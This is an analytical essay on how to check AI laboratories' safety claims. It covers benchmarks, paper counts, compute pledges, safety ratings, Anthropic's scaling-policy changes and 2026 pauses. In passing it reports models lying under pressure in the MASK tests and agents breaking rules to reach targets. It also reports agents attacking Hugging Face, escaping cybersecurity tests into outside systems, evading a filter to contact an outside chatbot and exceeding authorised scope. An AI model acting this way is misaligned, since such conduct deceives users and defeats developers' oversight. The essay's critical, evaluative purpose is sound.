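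A company can also choose the safety test that suits it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four safety tests for agents ranked 12 models. It measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings don't agree and 1 when they are identical. The result was 0.10, below the 0.25 that four random rankings would average. The tests cover different dangers, so they needn't agree, but a model that comes first on one may come near the bottom on another. A company that reports only its best result can therefore mislead people, even if scores on that test don't correlate with capability.

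A newer test, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), separates accuracy from honesty, which TruthfulQA mixes together. It asks models factual questions in neutral terms to find out what they believe, then puts them under pressure to say something false. For example, a model might state the American poverty rate correctly when asked directly, then give a false figure when a user has a reason to want one. A model that gets the rate wrong both times is inaccurate but hasn't lied.

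In *The MASK Benchmark*, accuracy tended to rise with training compute across 27 models (a correlation of 87.3%), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9%). Among the best-known models, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. This is strong evidence that a more knowledgeable model isn't necessarily more honest, and that companies shouldn't present gains in accuracy as gains in honesty. According to the paper, Anthropic did this in 2023 by defining its honesty tests as checks for accurate and factual information.

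However, the scoring may partly explain the negative figure for honesty. The test doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model has no consistent belief for it to contradict. Smaller models know less, so they may have fewer chances to lie. Several members of the 2024 group also worked on MASK, so it isn't independent support for their approach.

New versions of a model don't reliably behave better either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules to reach a target. Its designers compared an older and a newer model from each of nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less in five families and more in four. The rate of misbehaviour rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

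### Checking a particular safety claim

Ren and colleagues recommended in 2024 that anyone who publishes a new safety test should report how closely its scores correlate with models' general capabilities. MASK's designers did something similar by reporting correlations with training compute. It is unclear whether any frontier laboratory routinely publishes such correlations beside its own safety scores. A laboratory could do so with fairly little extra work, because it usually runs both safety and capability tests on each new model.

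To find out whether a particular technique improves safety, a laboratory needs to train the same model with and without it and test both versions, because a correlation across many models can't show this. Suppose disguised harmful requests succeed 40% of the time against the ordinary version and 10% against the version with the new technique, while both score 80% on general exams. The technique has produced differential progress on jailbreaks, since it reduced them without raising general capability. If the exam score also rose to 83%, the laboratory could still fairly call the work safety research, though it would also have a commercial reason to fund it. If disguised requests still succeeded 40% of the time and only the exam score rose, the work would be capability research, even if the safety team had done it.

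A laboratory comparing versions of a model should also count how often each one refuses harmless requests, because a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing to answer anything. It should choose its tests before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the most flattering one. Outsiders may have to insist on this, because Ren and colleagues found that good testing habits tend to fade. Early researchers on image recognition used measures of robustness that adjusted for a model's general accuracy, but later researchers drifted towards measures on which a more accurate model could score better without any new safety work.

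## Do a laboratory's papers, staff and computing budget match its claims?

A laboratory can prove that a new technique makes its model safer and still spend nearly all its effort on making models more capable. Outsiders judge how much safety matters to a laboratory by its papers, staff, computing power and published policies. A laboratory can make all of these look better without doing more for safety, but some are much harder to inflate than others.

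### Counting papers

Delaney and colleagues counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included technical research that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They read the companies' websites and searched a public archive for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then used the titles and abstracts to place each of the 80 papers in the category that fitted best.

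| Kind of research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | 11% |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | 3% |
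| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms, or simple models built to show a fault such as deception | 1 | 1% |
| Safety when many AI systems interact | 0 | 0% |
| Control, or keeping a model harmless even if its aims are bad | 0 | 0% |

The largest category, human feedback, has 31 papers and is also the most useful for selling chatbots. It includes techniques, such as debate, that companies can't yet use in products, so excluding the whole category as product research would be too harsh. Doing so would leave 49 safety papers, so the total depends heavily on what the person counting accepts as safety work.

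Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, which do little to sell products. Research on model organisms might hurt a company, since a court could treat it as proof that the company knew about a danger. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and removing dangerous knowledge.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now mentor MATS fellows in both control and model organisms. This suggests that the forecast about control was right and the one about model organisms was too pessimistic. The mentors' listed subjects don't include multi-agent safety or safety by design. But the subjects staff mentor outsiders in are weak evidence of what a company's own researchers work on.

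A laboratory may have worked on a topic even where the table shows zero papers. DeepMind had a team studying how groups of AI systems interact, and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for whether they cooperate. The search missed work like this when, for example, the title lacked the right keywords or the first author was from another institution. Delaney and colleagues also had to correct their study in September 2024 because errors in their code had left out relevant papers.

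Unpublished research is a bigger gap, and it affects some subjects more than others. A company can safely publish most interpretability research, but a paper on how its model resists attack might help attackers. Companies may also hold back safety research that would make rivals' models more capable, or not bother to write it up. A low paper count in one subject may therefore reflect caution about publishing.

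### Have the companies published more since?

The Future of Life Institute has a newer count. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the AI Lab Watch website, collected the companies' research up to July 2025, and the institute's staff extended his list to the end of May 2026. They included anything that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from models with the wrong aims.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
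|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The institute found no such publications from xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or the Chinese developer Z.ai. But its reviewers credited Z.ai with some safety research built into its products, another example of work that a paper count misses.

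The three leading laboratories published 34 safety research items in 2024 and 38 in 2025. At their early 2026 rate, they would publish 48 in a full year. Anthropic's rate was about 19 a year, slightly below its 2025 total, in a year when its revenue grew about thirteenfold. These figures don't support a claim that safety research has grown as fast as the business, though it needn't do so. This count and the earlier one use different rules for what to include, so they can't be combined to show a longer trend.

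Both counts cover only large-scale risks, so a laboratory could publish 50 papers on discrimination or privacy without adding to either. The counts are therefore of little use to someone like Gebru, who wants to know whether companies study the harms their products already cause.

Neither count gives safety's share of all the research a laboratory publishes, and that share would be easy to misread. Suppose a laboratory publishes 200 papers a year, 20 of them about safety. It then keeps most of its capability research secret from competitors and publishes only 40 papers, including the same 20 on safety. Safety's share rises from 10% to 50%, although nobody has changed what they work on.

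A company could also raise its paper count by dividing one study into three papers, or by adding a word like "alignment" to a title so that an automated search finds it. Reading ten papers takes longer than counting a hundred, but it is a better way to judge whether the research addresses a serious danger.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Research on large models needs a great deal of computing power, and every team in a laboratory wants it. How a company divides it among teams is therefore better evidence of its priorities than a list of papers. OpenAI once gave outsiders a figure they could use to judge it.

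In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". In the same announcement, as quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024), it invited excellent researchers and engineers to join, so a researcher choosing between employers could reasonably have relied on the pledge.

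OpenAI dissolved the team the following May. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to six people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and when researchers asked for more between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

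Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to him. But Leike also said, under his own name, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share of compute at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

The sources disagreed about when the computing shortages began. Five said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, who soon returned as chief executive. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. If these sources are right, OpenAI's public promise depended on one man's standing in the company. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start, which would mean OpenAI was failing to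 keep its promise before the falling-out.

### 20% of what?

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, a team that got 1–2% in its first year was on schedule, but OpenAI dissolved it after ten months, long before the final instalment would have been due.

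The words "secured to date" also limited the promise to computing power the company had already secured. A company with 10,000 chips could promise 2,000 of them to safety research, grow to 100,000 chips in two years, and still keep its promise by leaving the safety team with the same 2,000. Safety's share would fall from 20% to 2%.

The age of the chips matters too. If new chips do three times as much work as old ones, and a team has 2% of the company's chips, all old, while the rest are new, the team has about 0.7% of the computing power. A company can also raise its safety figure by counting the computers that train its chatbot on human feedback. A useful figure would be safety research's share of all the company's computing work over the same period, with a list of the projects included.

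After the Superalignment team collapsed, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company would put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024), OpenAI was folding the team into its broader research. This could be good for safety, because researchers who work beside the product teams may influence products more than a separate group can. But it makes the company's safety effort much harder to measure, since outsiders can no longer see a safety team with its own staff and budget.

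### Counting staff

When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, it reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. Others had already left. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, gave Fortune (2024) his estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had gone. Fortune also named eight people who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. Outsiders can check names like these against later papers and new employers.

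Departures can also make a paper count out of date. Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, two of the eight, helped write Superalignment's paper on supervising stronger models. A count of OpenAI's safety papers would still include it after both had left and the team no longer existed.

Recent safety headcounts for particular companies are scarce, and a company that published one could largely choose whom to count. A laboratory with 40 alignment researchers might report a safety staff of 400 by adding the people who block abusive users, protect its computers from theft and answer regulators. All of these people make AI safer in some sense, but a recruit who expected 400 colleagues working on loss of control would be misled. Altman described OpenAI's plans in similarly broad terms. According to Tech Brew, he told the New Yorker that the company would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent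 projects".

A safety team's authority matters at least as much as its size, because ten people who can stop a launch may protect the public better than 100 who can only advise against it. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

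Headcounts are also becoming less informative because AI does some of the research. Before it was dissolved, the Superalignment team used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual parts of an older model, GPT-2, were doing. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, under its current safety policy, expects AI systems to do much of the work behind judgements about risk.

Suppose a laboratory has 50 safety researchers and 500 capability researchers, a ratio of one to ten. It gives each safety researcher enough computing power to run ten AI agents, and each capability researcher enough to run 100. The safety side then has 500 agents and the capability side has 50,000, a ratio of one to 100. Counting staff would therefore overstate the safety effort tenfold relative to capability work. Even the number of agents would be only a rough guide, because someone still has to check whether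 their work is good.

### Money and stock market filings

A company can leave its safety budget out of its stock market filings, because American accounting rules require it to report its total spending on research and development, not the part spent on safety. It has good reason to be careful about what it does say in a prospectus, since investors can sue over false statements.

Money given to outsiders is easier to check, because the recipients can confirm that it arrived. The Future of Life Institute lists a $7.5 million commitment by OpenAI to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute. It also lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5–15 million a year. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer researchers free use of their models, usually worth about $1,000 per award at Anthropic and up to $1,000 at OpenAI. These are small sums for such companies.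 Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, the new alignment organisation, was about 21 times OpenAI's $7.5 million commitment.

A small grants programme doesn't show that a company neglects safety, since it may prefer to hire researchers itself. But outside researchers can criticise the company without risking their jobs, as long as they don't depend on it for their next grant.

### How the AI Safety Index works

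Readers without time to study papers and budgets may prefer the overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and evidence available up to 3 June.

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from companies' documents, safety tests, news reports and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the areas they know, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, with adjustments for pluses and minuses. It averages the reviewers' grades in each area, then averages the six areas for the overall score.

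| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
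| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

OpenAI has a C on the scorecard, but the institute gives it a C+ elsewhere. OpenAI's score is only 0.02 below the usual value of a C+.

Grades in individual areas can matter more than the overall ranking. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms, although Meta ranked above both overall. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, no company scored above a D+. The reviewers found that none of the three leading companies had a convincing plan, and placed them above the others in this area only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Published papers therefore help raise these grades, so the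 index and a paper count are not independent evidence.

### What the grades leave out

The institute admits that it cannot verify individual companies' claims for the index and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. This is a serious weakness for anyone using the index to detect exaggeration. The institute also struggles to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use, and recommends the index for comparing how companies govern themselves.

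A company could raise its grade mainly by publishing documents. Suppose Mistral published a basic safety framework and a good whistleblower policy, and reviewers raised its marks for frameworks and governance by two points each, from an F to about a C. Its overall score would rise from 0.33 to 1.00, and it would move from last place to fifth without training any model differently. The documents would still have some value, because outsiders could hold Mistral to them later.

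Mistral has a different objection to the method. It told AFP that the assessment framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). This is a fair complaint about the indicator on stopping users from removing a model's safeguards, because Mistral makes open models and a company has little control over a model once people have downloaded it. But the institute also recognises that open models give outside researchers valuable access, and a developer of open models can still publish a safety framework. Mistral didn't answer the institute's questionnaire either.

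The institute campaigns as well as grading companies. Alongside the grades, its chair, Max Tegmark, warned that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could decline to endorse a ban and still be careful with its models. The seven reviewers are independent, but the institute chose them and keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

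People worried about present harms also have grounds for complaint. The current harms area relies heavily on standard safety tests, and scores on some of these tests mostly reflect general ability. One reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees that it probably understates the damage, because effects such as lost independence of mind, harm to education and environmental costs are hard to measure.

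The reviewers raised the possibility of safetywashing. One complained that companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. Anthropic can truthfully advertise that it ranked first, but customers should also know that its grade was a C+.

### A procedure for checking a laboratory

A reader can apply the following checks to any laboratory. They start with the evidence that is hardest to fake.

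1. Look for decisions in which the company gave up sales, a contract or its lead over rivals for the sake of safety. Check whether it would have made the same decision for commercial reasons.
2. Ask what share of all its computing power went to safety research last year, which projects the figure includes and who outside the company checked it. Ignore a percentage that comes without a total and a timetable. A recruit considering Superalignment in 2023 could have asked for the first year's allocation in writing.
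3. Find out whether outside testers examined the latest model before the company's staff began to use it widely, who paid them, and whether they could publish bad results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.
4. Identify who can delay a release and whether they have ever done so. Then take the names on the company's safety papers from two years ago and see how many still work there.
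5. Read a sample of recent safety papers. Note which dangers they leave out, and whether the company would have needed the same research to improve its product. For a new technique, look for a comparison of the same model with and without it.
6. Use outside ratings to find evidence, and read the reasons for each grade before the overall score. Give little credit for a policy until the company has had to follow it.
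7. Leave the company's mission statement, headcount and number of papers until last, because it can improve all three with a new label.

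## Do laboratories keep safety commitments that cost them something?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The promise was in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company called each set of protections an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

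Anthropic kept to its Responsible Scaling Policy while the burden was manageable. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include automatic filters against dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. When Anthropic announced a change to the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it said that ASL-3 had come at a reasonable cost but that higher levels might not.

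Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its safety policy. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials take so much time that more powerful models exist by the time they end. Second, governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

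Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Semafor reported that under the policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

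Heidy Khlaaf saw the change as Anthropic dropping a marketing pose. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises the companies, objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Calvin's complaints and a long reply in which Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made a different defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company could always revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

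If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic broke no rule, but its promise was weaker than it appeared to a recruit who hadn't read the exceptions. Announcing the change was more honest than quietly weakening the definitions would have been. But Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it removed the promise before having to choose between pausing and falling behind, and nobody can know which it would have chosen.

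The replacement has also changed quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three revisions in the 29 months before version 3.0 and four more in the five months after. Anyone holding the company to a commitment has to check which version was in force at the time.

The new policy relies on disclosure, so the accuracy of the Risk Reports matters. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible.

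METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its researchers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see the private version, but that version was less reassuring than the public one.

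### Pauses, delays and transfers in 2026

Amodei says Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed and profit. Several decisions in 2026 tested promises like this at Anthropic and OpenAI. The table draws on Amodei's reply to Calvin, an August post by Anthropic called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and OpenAI's announcements as Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India reported them.

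| Decision | Likely cost | Main evidence | Other possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept its Mythos models from general release between February and June | Sales and part of its lead | Amodei's account | Publicity, or a shortage of computing power |
| Anthropic set strict filters on biology questions | Customers in biomedical research | Amodei's account, which users can check | Fear of lawsuits |
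| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run | Time | OpenAI's announcements | Repairing its reputation after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks | Time | Anthropic's August post | Fixing faults that its own incidents had exposed |
| Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | New product features | Anthropic's August post | Customers want reliable and private products |
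| OpenAI paused training and other tool-using work on its most capable models in September | Progress on its next models | OpenAI's report | Pressure from officials and the press |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model | A Wall Street Journal report | A model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product |

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses followed incidents the companies had caused. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's Claude models had escaped from cybersecurity tests and entered outside organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts. OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

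Pausing work after a safety incident can cost a laboratory money, but one that cared only about profit might still pause, because an incident makes looking careful more valuable. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of commitment to safety than the same pause would have been before the incident. Pausing can also help a laboratory in court. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth and speed before safety.

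The pauses may still have protected people, because an AI company that repairs its test environments makes another escape less likely, whatever its motive. But the companies supplied most of the evidence about what they stopped and for how long, and outsiders would need training records to confirm it.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Reuters, citing the Journal, said that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back, because a bank wouldn't want an agent that ignored its instructions, but it also had a commercial reason to release the model and hope that customers wouldn't notice.

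The transfer of 150 engineers is hard to judge without knowing how many product engineers the company had, how long the transferred engineers stayed, and what they worked on. It would be a drastic change for a company with 300 product engineers and a modest one for a company with 1,500. Security staff might stop a criminal from stealing a dangerous model, but reliability work might make the chatbot crash less often, which is valuable to customers but has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

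Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos and on biology are better evidence, because Amodei describes them as precautions against harm that others might do. He says the company first had Mythos-class models in February but offered them only to selected partners for cyber defence until it had stronger safeguards in June. Many companies used the time to secure their systems. He thinks Anthropic gave up a significant part of its lead of several months.

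Anthropic's biology filters block many harmless questions. Amodei says that biologists joke about them and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. The claim that the filters block harmless questions is the easiest to check, since anyone can put the same harmless biology questions to several companies' models and count the refusals. Mowshowitz accepts that the acts on Amodei's list had substantial costs, though he thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases.

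Amodei also lists Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies and its conflict with the US government in February. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training that same month. Its record is therefore mixed. It was willing to risk its business over surveillance and autonomous weapons, but not to guarantee that it would stop training models while its competitors continued.

### Did Anthropic slow down?

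On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what uncontrolled agents could do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his estimate that an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

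He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them permanently, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian countries. He did not propose that anyone stop training models. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. The other steps need the cooperation of rivals and governments, and some forms of coordination between companies might be illegal without government support.

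Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft prospectus, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed to the tension between calling for restraint and asking investors for money. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* described readings of the essay ranging from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a proposal that didn't go nearly far enough.

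The journalist Judd Legum raised a more testable objection in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, that nothing showed Anthropic itself was slowing down. Calvin's list supports him, since it includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research. Calvin also cited the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the deals, the chip team and the computing power used for research were ordinary business that predated his call, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other items on the list better.

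METR then published the best available evidence on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October. They estimated that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought most of it came from AI's help with research. Staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

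This supports Legum, but METR compared a whole year with the period before it, and only about six weeks of that year came after Amodei's essay. A slowdown that began in September would barely show. Anthropic did finish training one unreleased model in September or October, though the training may have started before the essay appeared. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Still, Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in a year that included its suspension of riskier training environments.

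Amodei could answer that he asked the industry to slow down together. In his view, a responsible company influences the others much more if it has one of the best models, so slowing down alone would waste that influence. Someone who accepts this can call for a slowdown and keep developing models without hypocrisy. But the call then requires no sacrifice from Anthropic until its rivals or the government agree to it, so it is poor evidence that the company is willing to make one.

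At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. One of the principles is a speed limit meant to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR could test the effect of the voluntary steps by repeating its measurement in a year. If Anthropic's models were still improving at twice the old rate, Legum's objection would be much stronger.

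### Are the promised evaluators in place?

Anthropic has largely kept its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October it said six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

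The terms seem to have improved under pressure. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological part of the August Risk Report, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Independence is a bigger problem with Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of the companies' models.

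Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment on the day of Amodei's essay. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, who may interview only staff OpenAI selects |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
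| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |

These are serious investigations by credible groups, but they don't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and that none has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That check was a main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Transluce hopes to study in 2027 how test results influence model release decisions, which would come closer to that check.

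OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to hide data just because they were unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo may also tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions, so they would at least know when important evidence was missing.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that no colleague could give him a good reason why they had to after Altman's public commitment. OpenAI's stated reason for firing the three was that they had shared information improperly during outside safety work. They therefore have a grievance, but the terms of the agreements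 support their complaint. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and connects them to the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September.

Even when outside researchers get generous access, the public may not be able to check their findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was separate from the new embedded programme, reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons may be sincere,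 but either would justify the same redactions, so readers can't tell from the redactions which mattered more.

### Regulation in public and in particular bills

Companies that call for regulation in general can still oppose or weaken specific bills. Anthropic acted consistently with its calls for regulation when it supported California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when regulating AI was very unpopular.

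Anthropic took a political risk, but the law required little new of it because it had had a published policy of this kind since 2023. According to Lawfare, Amodei cites the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue as proof that Anthropic tries to spare small companies. Start-ups dispute that the threshold spares them higher compliance costs. The threshold weakens the accusation that Anthropic wants rules to crush small rivals, but the start-ups' experience would be better evidence than the law's text.

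By June 2026 Amodei was asking for much more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that politics moved far too slowly for AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he now wanted qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

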